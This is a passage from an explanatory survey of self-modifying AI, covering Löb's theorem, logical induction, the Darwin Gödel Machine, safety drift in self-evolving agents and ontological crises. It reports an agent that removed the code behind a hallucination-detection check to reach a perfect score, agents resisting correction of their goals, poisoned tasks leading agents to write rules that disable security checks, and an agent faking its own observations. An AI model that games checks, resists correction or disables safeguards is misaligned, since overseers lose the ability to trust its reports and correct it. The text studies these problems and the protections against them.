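A program that leaves its software alone keeps searching for rewrites, so the proof must show that rewriting now has higher expected utility than waiting for a better rewrite the search might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal. The proof also covers the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, because these affect expected utility too.

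### What the proof takes for granted

The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false, just as the clean children's repaired beliefs were. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that burns a litre of petrol an hour and looks for hidden fuel depots. Suppose its designer has added a false axiom that every depot refills overnight. Once the robot has found a depot, it may be able to prove that it should delete its search code because looking for others wastes fuel. The proof is valid, but the depot runs dry and the robot can no longer look for another.

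An observation can contradict an axiom, but Schmidhuber gives the machine no rule for deciding which axiom to give up. The machine records its sensor readings as theorems. If the axioms imply that a gauge will read "full" and it reads "empty", the machine can derive a contradiction. In classical logic it can then prove anything, including that any rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions, since a prediction with a probability below 1 can fail without contradicting them. This is the Bayesian reply again, and it still requires the designer to have given the truth some probability.

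The machine can change its axioms, for example by adding theorems that follow from them, to find later proofs faster. It can also change its utility function if it proves that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. In both cases, the machine uses its old premises to evaluate the new ones. Replacing axioms with their consequences cannot correct a false axiom by adding a truth that the old axioms did not imply.

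### Löb's theorem

Suppose the machine is evaluating a new version of itself with a better proof searcher and the same axioms. It cannot work out everything the new version will do, since the new version is useful partly because it will find proofs the current one has not found. To approve the rewrite, the machine needs a general principle that if the new version proves an action is good, then the action is good.

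In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that limits such principles. Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. For any statement S,

if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S.

So T can prove "If T proves S, then S" only if it can already prove S. The argument uses a self-referential statement L: "If T proves L, then S."

1. Suppose T proves L. T can verify its own proofs, so it also proves "T proves L". From these two statements it can derive S.
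2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves S, then S". Together with step 2, this gives "if T proves L, then S".
4. That statement is L, so T proves L. By step 1, it also proves S.

When S is "0 = 1", Löb's theorem implies that if a theory proves that it will never prove "0 = 1", then it also proves "0 = 1". A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

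In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied this to agents that build very similar agents, which build similar ones in turn, like repeating tiles. They found that the most straightforward way to formalise such agents runs into what they call the Löbian obstacle.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a simple agent design to show the difficulty. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component that looks for better ones. The component's suggestions may be bad, so the agent accepts one only with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If everything T proves is true, the agent never chooses an action with lower expected utility than the fallback.

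An outsider can accept that argument, but the agent cannot use it to approve a successor that works the same way and also uses T. To do so, the agent would have to prove in T that whatever T proves about the successor's actions is true. By Löb's theorem, T could prove this only if it also proved that no possible action is worse than the fallback. The agent can still check any particular proof the successor gives it, but it cannot use this argument to approve the successor before seeing those proofs.

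Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines have this problem too. To approve a rewrite, the machine must prove that changing is better than staying the same. If it stays the same, its later actions will depend on a proof system that it cannot prove consistent. If that system is inconsistent, the machine could approve anything, including, by luck, the best possible policy. It cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that changing is strictly better.

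Some rewrites avoid the problem. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, while the machine's initial software goes through a long, unrewarded set-up phase. A short proof shows that the machine should start pressing at once. The new program needs no proof searcher, so the machine doesn't have to trust one. The problem is harder when the rewrite leaves the machine able to keep improving itself.

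### Weaker successors and an unpressed button

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would allow only a thousand rewrites, and each version could prove less than the one that built it.

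A designer might instead add an axiom stating that whatever the agent's own theory proves is true. By Löb's theorem, this makes the theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares give an informal example of what can go wrong, called the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and it reasons as follows:

1. If I wait, my next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later.
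2. I trust my next version's proofs, so the button will get pressed in either case.
3. I can therefore wait.

The next version is in the same position and reasons in the same way, so no version ever presses the button. An agent that uses ZFC cannot prove step 2, so it presses the button now. Here the Löbian obstacle prevents a bad decision, and any way around it must avoid bringing the paradox back.

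Fallenstein found a better solution in 2013, an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. An agent using one theory can trust the next, so it can justify rewriting itself indefinitely. This trust covers only statements of the form "at every time, X holds", where a program can check X at any given time. "The AI never destroys the world" can have this form, but "Somebody will eventually press the button" does not, because no amount of waiting would refute it.

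Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to expected utility by giving later rewards less weight. If each step counts half as much as the one before, everything after the first ten steps is worth at most 1/1024 of the possible total. The agent can therefore compare two actions to within a known margin by considering only a finite period. This covers many goals, but not those that give the distant future full weight. The method also assumes that the agent can describe its expected utility precisely in the language of set theory.

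*Vingean Reflection*, a set of notes from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that two methods avoid both the obstacle and the paradox, but explains why neither is satisfactory. The consistency waterfall allows an unlimited line of successors, but the agent can trust them only if each differs from the last, so it has to keep modifying itself. Model polymorphism lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself about future decisions, but not about the decision it is making now.

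The same notes describe an agent that runs out of memory, proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. When it reads the notebook a week later, it can infer that it proved the theorem, but because of Löb's theorem it cannot infer that what it proved is true. This matters for belief repair because the Uranus agent could correct its beliefs only by going back to what it had recorded. The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed letting the agent act on a statement whenever it can prove that it proved that statement. This solves the notebook problem but not the original problem about successors.

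### Trust without certainty

*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes another approach, which uses high probability instead of proof. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as a separate program lists theorems. The probabilities work like prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. No trader using a reasonably fast program must be able to make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. This requirement is weaker than immunity to every Dutch book, and a program can meet it.

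Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its future self. Suppose it now gives a statement a probability of 0.4. Its probability for the statement, conditional on later giving it more than 0.9, should be about 0.9 or higher. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the inductor does not treat its later beliefs as certain to be true. The exact version of the result replaces the sharp cut-off at 0.9 with a gradual one, to avoid trouble with statements about the inductor's own probabilities, such as "this statement will have a probability below 0.9".

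A logical inductor can also become confident, within limits, that its theory is consistent. If the theory is consistent, then for any computable length limit that grows over time, the inductor's probability that no contradiction has a proof within that limit approaches 1. Its probability that the theory contains no contradiction at all stays below 1, as one would expect from Gödel's theorem.

These guarantees hold in the long run and don't specify how long an agent must wait before it can rely on them. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. The self-trust result covers the same inductor at a later time, not a successor with a different design, and it concerns beliefs rather than actions. A logical inductor also assumes its axioms are true. If they are consistent but include a false statement about petrol depots, the probability it assigns to that statement approaches 1. The method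 therefore shows how an agent can trust its own reasoning about its premises without establishing that the premises are true.

A contributor to the Alignment Forum discussion *seeking collaborators* says they lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. But Fallenstein and Soares note that an earlier probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues is subject to a version of the procrastination paradox.

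### Would the program change its own goal?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what an agent would do if it could rewrite its utility function or its policy, the rule by which it selects actions. In the paper's example, a chess program that earns rewards for playing well finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum.

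Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it earns an average of 0.6 per move while it is trying to win, and would earn 0.1 if it stopped trying. Each later move counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a constant reward of *r* is worth *r* / (1 − 0.9), or 10*r*. The table shows how much three types of agent would value each choice, counting from the next move on.

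| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present goal | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present goal | the policy it will have then | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that changing its goal will affect how it plays, so it has no preference about whether to do so and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that it would play badly with a changed goal, so it leaves its goal alone.

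Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its own calculation, every policy it switches to will act equally well by its original utility function. The agent may still make harmless changes, but it won't adopt a policy that would act worse after some observation. It gives every observation a positive probability, so adopting such a policy would lower its expected utility.

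The theorem covers only situations the agent can reach. It assumes that the agent knows which actions will change it and how, and that it can calculate the best policy exactly. Such an agent can predict what its successor will do, so it doesn't need to trust the successor's proofs and avoids the Löbian obstacle. A program with limited computing power doesn't have this advantage. The model also leaves out belief repair, because it lets the agent rewrite its goal and policy but not its beliefs.

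A stable goal is a problem if the designers made a mistake in the utility function, because Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist correction. The agent may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility according to its present beliefs. If those beliefs are false, it may never find out, like the tribe that never skipped its dawn ritual. The theorem also doesn't prevent the chess program from tampering with the board instead of its goal, and it assumes that the old goal still makes sense after the agent's picture of the world has changed.

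### Tests instead of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement for proof. They argue that nobody can prove in practice whether most changes to an AI system will help. For instance, whether a new tool for running tests helps a coding program depends on how the underlying language model was trained. Their system therefore makes a change, then tests it.

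The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The model's weights stay fixed, while the agent can rewrite the code that gives the model its tools, instructions and working methods. The system repeats four steps:

1. It selects a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its own performance and proposes an improvement.
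3. The parent edits a copy of its code to make the change.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Weak agents stay in the archive because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix problems in real software projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. For the last two rows, the researchers gave the agents from the first SWE-bench run a different language model.

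| Benchmark and model | First agent | Best later agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |

The improvements included editing files more precisely and making several attempts at a task, then choosing the best. They also helped models that the system had not used during its search, so they were not specific to one model. The system did worse when the researchers used the same unchanged agent to make every change, and also when they removed the archive.

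Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle because nobody has to trust a new agent before seeing what it does. But a good score is evidence only about tasks like those in the test. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that is better at coding is better at improving itself, since improving itself is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent can be better at coding without being better at improving itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), their system instead guides its search by a measure applied to an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants.

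### How one agent passed a check without solving the problem

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the language model. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a set of tests and that all had passed, when it had not run any.

To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code put markers in its log whenever the model really used a tool. If the model imitated a tool call in its ordinary text, it tended to copy the markers too, so markers in that text exposed the imitation. An agent could score up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks. One agent reached 1.67 by improving how it detected and removed invented tool calls. Another reached 2 after two rounds of changes by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the check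 could no longer detect them.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and they report that such gaming happened more often when the code was visible. Hiding it was not enough, because the check relied on markers that the agent's own code produced, and the premise that those markers would always be there was false.

### What happens to safety as agents change

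An agent can also become less safe without gaming anything. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve through experience and found that the changes often had harmful side effects. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and some introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused tools. This happened even to agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time.

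*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports cases in which changes to agents' models, memories, tools and working procedures made them less safe. Almost all the evidence comes from agents that work with text and code. The exception is SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen. Its rate of unsafe completions on the RiOSWorld benchmark rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. The survey also describes agents that became easier to attack on dangerous tasks after gathering experience only from harmless ones.

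False premises can also come from outside. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) reviews systems that rewrite their harness, the code and instructions around a language model. It reports that tampering with a few training tasks can lead an agent to write a permanent rule that turns off security checks. The agent then follows this rule on later, untampered tasks. Deleting the source of such a rule may not remove it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments in which harmful skills remained after the records they came from were gone. A truth maintenance system would withdraw such a skill once its only support was gone, but only if the agent had recorded where the skill came from.

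Ordinary software tests may miss these changes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that checking whether a change worsens performance does not establish that it preserves safety. In its example, an agent has a note to retry failed tasks with a shorter plan. After some tasks fail because consent was missing, the agent changes the note to require confirmation before any action on an external account. If the agent later dropped this rule to save time, it might score better on every test of speed and success.

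Self-modification can also make later correction harder. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that if there is no limit on how far an agent can expand or reshape what it is able to learn, a finite number of corrections may no longer generalise. For example, an agent with a very flexible set of hypotheses could receive ten corrections, treat each as a separate exception, and behave as before in the eleventh case.

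### Keeping the judge out of reach

A natural safeguard is to prevent the agent from editing whatever evaluates its changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. Their system already fixes some parts, including the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system that can also modify the mechanism by which it improves itself. The researchers keep the final test tasks hidden, but acknowledge that an agent could still game the scores it sees during training.

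*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with a stricter separation. A protected part of the system grades each solution in its own sandbox, an isolated environment the agent cannot enter, and never relies on the agent's account of what it did. The system rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte, and holds for review any change that produces a suspiciously large gain. Even so, the people who wrote the graders made mistakes in two of them, which agents could exploit for a full round without altering the graders, until the researchers fixed them.

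The main objection to a fixed judge is that its test may rest on a false assumption. Read-only storage can stop an agent from changing the test, but it then protects the assumption too. A judge that nobody can change has the same weakness as a protected core of beliefs in screened revision, or a Bayesian prior of 1. But if the agent can change the judge, a higher score may mean only that the test has become easier.

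The two dangers call for different restrictions. People, but not the agent, should be able to edit the judge, and they need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* proposes a way to check a new judge. Researchers save a set of agents, evaluate each one with the old judge and the new one, and compare the results with a protected reference. Suppose the old judge accepts four of ten agents, and the new judge accepts those four and three more. The researchers can then use the reference to check whether the three extra agents do better work.

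The reference can be wrong too, so it helps if it depends on different assumptions. In the case of the missing markers, a second test that read the same log would have given the same wrong result, but a record of tool calls kept by the operating system could have exposed the mistake.

People also need to be able to act on what they find. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends continual checks, because the agent's tasks and the tests can both drift. It also recommends separate controls on what the agent learns and what it may do. Restoring an earlier version of the code can remove a bad rule, but it can't reverse a payment the agent made while following that rule. The paper therefore recommends spending limits and requiring authorisation before actions with serious consequences.

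## A new picture of the world: what happens to goals defined in the old one

The realistic chess program kept its goal because it could foresee the harm in changing it. An agent can do this only while its model of the world still contains the things its goal refers to. Suppose an agent has learned classical physics, and its designer has told it to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, which may not contain atoms. Its predictions improve, but its utility function no longer assigns a value to anything in the model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model contains.

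Improving a model causes a crisis when new states replace the old ones, but many improvements keep the old states. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) describes an agent that trains in a simulator and then corrects its predictions to match the real environment. Its states stay the same, so its old reward function still works. In the example of awareness growth, the pump program likewise kept its first three causes when it added a fourth.

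### Translating the goal

De Blanc's proposal is to translate the old utility function into the new ontology. It represents each ontology as a finite-state model. At every step the agent acts, and the model moves to a hidden state that depends, with some randomness, on the action and the previous state. The new state then determines the probability of each sensor reading. Both models use the same actions and readings, so the agent can compare them:

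1. A map φ gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. A second map, φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones, though it need not be an exact inverse.
2. The agent predicts the result of an action in the new model by a detour. It translates the new state into old states, applies the action there, and translates the result back. It also makes the opposite detour, using the new model to predict the old one.
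3. It checks that translated states produce similar sensor readings.
4. It adds up the mismatches, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and chooses the maps with the smallest total. If a model is certain of an outcome and the detour gives it probability *q*, the divergence is −ln *q*, which is 0 when *q* is 1 and grows without limit as *q* approaches 0.
5. It gives each new state *s* the average utility of the old states *o* that *s* maps to:

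U_new(s) = the sum of φ(o | s) × U_old(o) over all old states o.

Suppose a robot thinks its flat has two rooms, and its goal assigns a utility of 1 to the east room and 0 to the west room. It can move east or west, and stays where it is if it hits an outer wall. Its light sensor reads "dark" in the west room and "bright" in the east. The robot then discovers that the flat has three rooms in a row, and that the sensor is equally likely to give either reading in the middle one. The best φ is as follows.

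| New room | Probability of old west | Probability of old east | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| East | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the other direction, the old west room becomes the new west room with probability 0.66 and the middle room with probability 0.34. The old east room divides in the same way between the new east room and the middle room. The total mismatch is 4.99. It can't be 0, because a model with two rooms can't fully reproduce the behaviour of one with three. For example, moving east from the new west room always leads to the middle room, but the detour gives this result a probability of only 0.34, which adds about 1.1 to the total. If φ treated the middle room as 90 per cent east, the total would be at least 5.59.

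The robot still prefers the east room, as its designer would probably expect. But if it had to choose between the middle room for certain and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the east room and a 60 per cent chance of the west room, it would now choose the middle room. It values the middle room half as much as the east one because of how the rooms are connected and what the sensor reads, not because the designer decided it should.

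De Blanc tested the method on a corridor that turns out to have five squares instead of four, where the agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end. A simple search found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares, so only the new right-hand end had a utility of 1. De Blanc notes that mapping from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the ends, but the middle square of the five returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28.

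De Blanc acknowledges that the method is too slow for large models. Later work has made similar comparisons faster. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) gives a faster algorithm for calculating a standard measure of how differently two systems behave. It proves that this measure equals the smallest average difference between their states, over all ways of matching those states as both run. The measure usually compares the rewards of states as well as what happens next. After an ontological crisis the new states have no rewards, so an agent would have to compare something else, such as sensor readings.

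### Two perfect maps, two different goals

In another example, the robot is in a dark building where its sensor always gives the same reading. It believes there are two rooms, a workshop and a store, and its only action is to go through a door into the other room. Its goal is to be in the workshop. It then learns that there are three rooms in a row, and that its action in the middle room takes it through one of the two doors at random.

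One map treats both end rooms as the workshop and the middle room as the store. Another swaps them. Under either map, each action takes the robot from the workshop to the store or back, as the old model predicts. Both maps have a total mismatch of exactly 0, but one makes the end rooms worth 1 and the middle room worth 0, while the other does the reverse. If the robot averaged the two, every room would be worth 0.5 and it would have no reason to go anywhere.

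A record of the past could break the tie. If the robot remembers starting in the workshop, and the new model places that start in the middle room, the second map is right. De Blanc's criterion compares only the rules of the two models, so it leaves such records out. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) similarly concludes that when a system can translate its internal states into human concepts in several sound ways, a separate mechanism has to select one.

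A perfect fit can mean even less in a neural network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can match any network to any algorithm. They matched untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. When they replaced the models' internal values with values from other sentences, the outputs changed as the algorithm predicted 100 per cent of the time. Researchers can avoid such empty matches by allowing only simple maps, such as linear ones, but this assumes that the network stores its concepts in a simple way.

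### Which concepts carry over?

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when a concept is certain to have a counterpart in another agent's model. It considers two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities they infer rather than observe. The observations are split into two sets, and once either agent's variable is known, one set must provide no further information about the other. An agent can then guarantee that its variable is a function of the other agent's, whatever variable the other uses, if and only if it could determine its own variable from either set of observations alone.

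The "only if" part has a short proof. The other agent could use either the first set of observations or the second as its latent variable, so a concept that is certain to carry over must be recoverable from either set alone.

Temperature meets these conditions, at least approximately. In a gas at equilibrium, either of two well-separated regions is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one region give no further information about the other. This is encouraging for de Blanc's first agent, whose goal was a temperature. But Wentworth and Lorell point out that many sets of observations have no such variable. Their theorem also covers only observations on which the old and new models agree, and an agent usually changes models because the new one makes different predictions.

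Experiments give some evidence that separately trained models develop similar concepts. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models with different vision systems to predict the results of actions in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope-handling task. The models with transformer-based vision grew more similar in which situations they represented as alike. For several pairs, the researchers could join layers of one model to layers of another with little loss in planning performance. The representations of a model with an older, convolutional vision system remained different from the others.

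Researchers disagree about how much models converge. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that larger models increasingly agree on which examples are neighbours, but most of the apparent growth in overall similarity disappears after a correction for chance. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues attribute such disagreements to researchers' different criteria for a match. Agreement about neighbours might help an agent find the new counterpart of a valued state, but it wouldn't determine how much better that state is than another.

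Even a good translation requires decisions about cases that the old concept didn't distinguish. *Ontology identification* describes a hypothetical agent that should make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Its designers know about atoms but not nuclei. When the agent discovers nuclei, it seems natural to redefine carbon as an atom whose nucleus has six protons. Carbon-14 fits this definition but has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and the old goal doesn't specify whether it should count. Choosing a translation therefore also means choosing what to value. This seems a more serious difficulty than the slowness of the search, because a faster computer would not remove it.

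*Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) offers a way to avoid forcing an answer. It gives each statement an inner and an outer translation, for use when the other language has no exact equivalent. An agent could treat ordinary carbon as the inner translation and all carbon as the outer one, then ask its designers only about the cases in between.

Refusing the new ontology would be worse. Suppose the diamond agent can consider only universes made of classical atoms. To explain the results of quantum experiments, it would have to conclude that a giant computer made of classical atoms was simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe containing the computer. Like the agent that was certain there was no further planet, it would keep a false assumption by adopting a much stranger belief.

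### Goals about observations

A designer could avoid having to translate the goal by defining it in terms of what the agent observes. The agent's model may change completely, but its camera still produces the same kind of picture. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, chooses actions to maximise the rewards that arrive through an input channel.

Goals about observations are a problem because designers usually want something to happen in the world, and observations are only a sign that it has happened. An agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds can take control of its camera and show itself pictures without making any diamonds. This is easier for more capable agents. A goal about observations also depends on the sensors staying the same. De Blanc leaves open what to do when a designer replaces them, and an agent with a new kind of camera would need its goal translated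 after all.

A compromise is to define the goal over a few properties that every model must include. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) does this with properties such as a player's coordinates on a grid. The designer can then write a new goal in terms of the coordinates without retraining the model. This works as long as the chosen properties keep their meaning, as grid coordinates do. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the terms people use to express their values often don't. A designer might define transparency as giving clear explanations, but that definition fails once a system can give clear explanations that don't reflect its actual reasoning.

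### The old goal as evidence

The third response is to treat the old utility function as a clue to what the designers wanted. The diamond agent would ask why they specified carbon. If they wanted gemstones, carbon-14 would be a poor choice because it is radioactive. *GIFT* (2026) applies this idea to robots that learn rewards from demonstrations. A robot that has seen people use only a paintbrush may give arbitrary values to modelling clay, even when the two serve the same purpose. *GIFT* proposes basing the reward on the person's underlying intention.

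An agent can seldom be sure what that intention was, and feedback may not be enough to determine it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that answers questions about things its developers cannot observe, such as whether the sun shone at a weather station that doesn't record sunshine. The developers reward correct answers to questions they can check. An honest AI would do well in this training, but so would one that gives whatever answer people would judge to be true. The paper proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem is about answers, but the same problem affects goals. What the designers want can match what they would approve of in every case they can check, but differ from it in a world they don't understand.

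Asking the designers helps with cases like carbon-14, but the agent must first identify the designers. If its old model defined programmers as arrangements of atoms, a change of ontology could make "programmer" as unclear as "diamond". The designers may not know the answer either. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, who works on extending concepts to new situations, says that in extreme cases "it's really not clear what to do".

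### How people cope

People have been through changes like this, such as when they learned that human bodies consist of atoms and went on caring about each other. In the online discussion *which values are stable under ontology*, Thane Ruthenis argues that people simply redefined what they valued in the new terms, and suggests that surviving such changes may be part of what makes something a value. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) argues instead that people cope because their goals are imprecise. On that view, an artificial agent with an exact utility function would lack the imprecision that helps people adapt.

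Both explanations may overstate how much translating people do. Human desires attach to built-in ways of recognising people, and learning physics doesn't remove these. Someone who knows that a friend consists of atoms still sees a friend. Most people have therefore added a new model and kept the old one. They are more like the robot that corrected its predictions and kept its states than like an agent whose old states have disappeared. The human case shows that an agent can accept a new physics and keep its values. It also suggests that agents should use models with several levels, so that "person" or "diamond" can remain alongside "quantum field". But it doesn't provide a rule for finding people in a model that contains only quantum fields.

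There may be more than one way to carry a goal over into a new picture of the world. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) imagines two people who both think coercion is wrong and then come to see their own minds as collections of competing parts. One decides that coercion is wrong only when it is done to other people. The other stops using guilt to force parts of their own mind into line. They started with much the same value and learned the same thing, but now disagree about how to live.

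Religious belief is a harder case for Ruthenis. If a believer values certain things only because God commands them, losing the belief removes the reason for valuing them. Ruthenis replies that these values were never basic, and that the person will turn to their more basic ones. Another participant objects that the believer might not accept the unbeliever they become as a legitimate successor, even if the unbeliever is content with the change. People are usually satisfied with their values after a crisis, but this is therefore weak evidence that they kept their old values, because they are judging the change by the values they have now.
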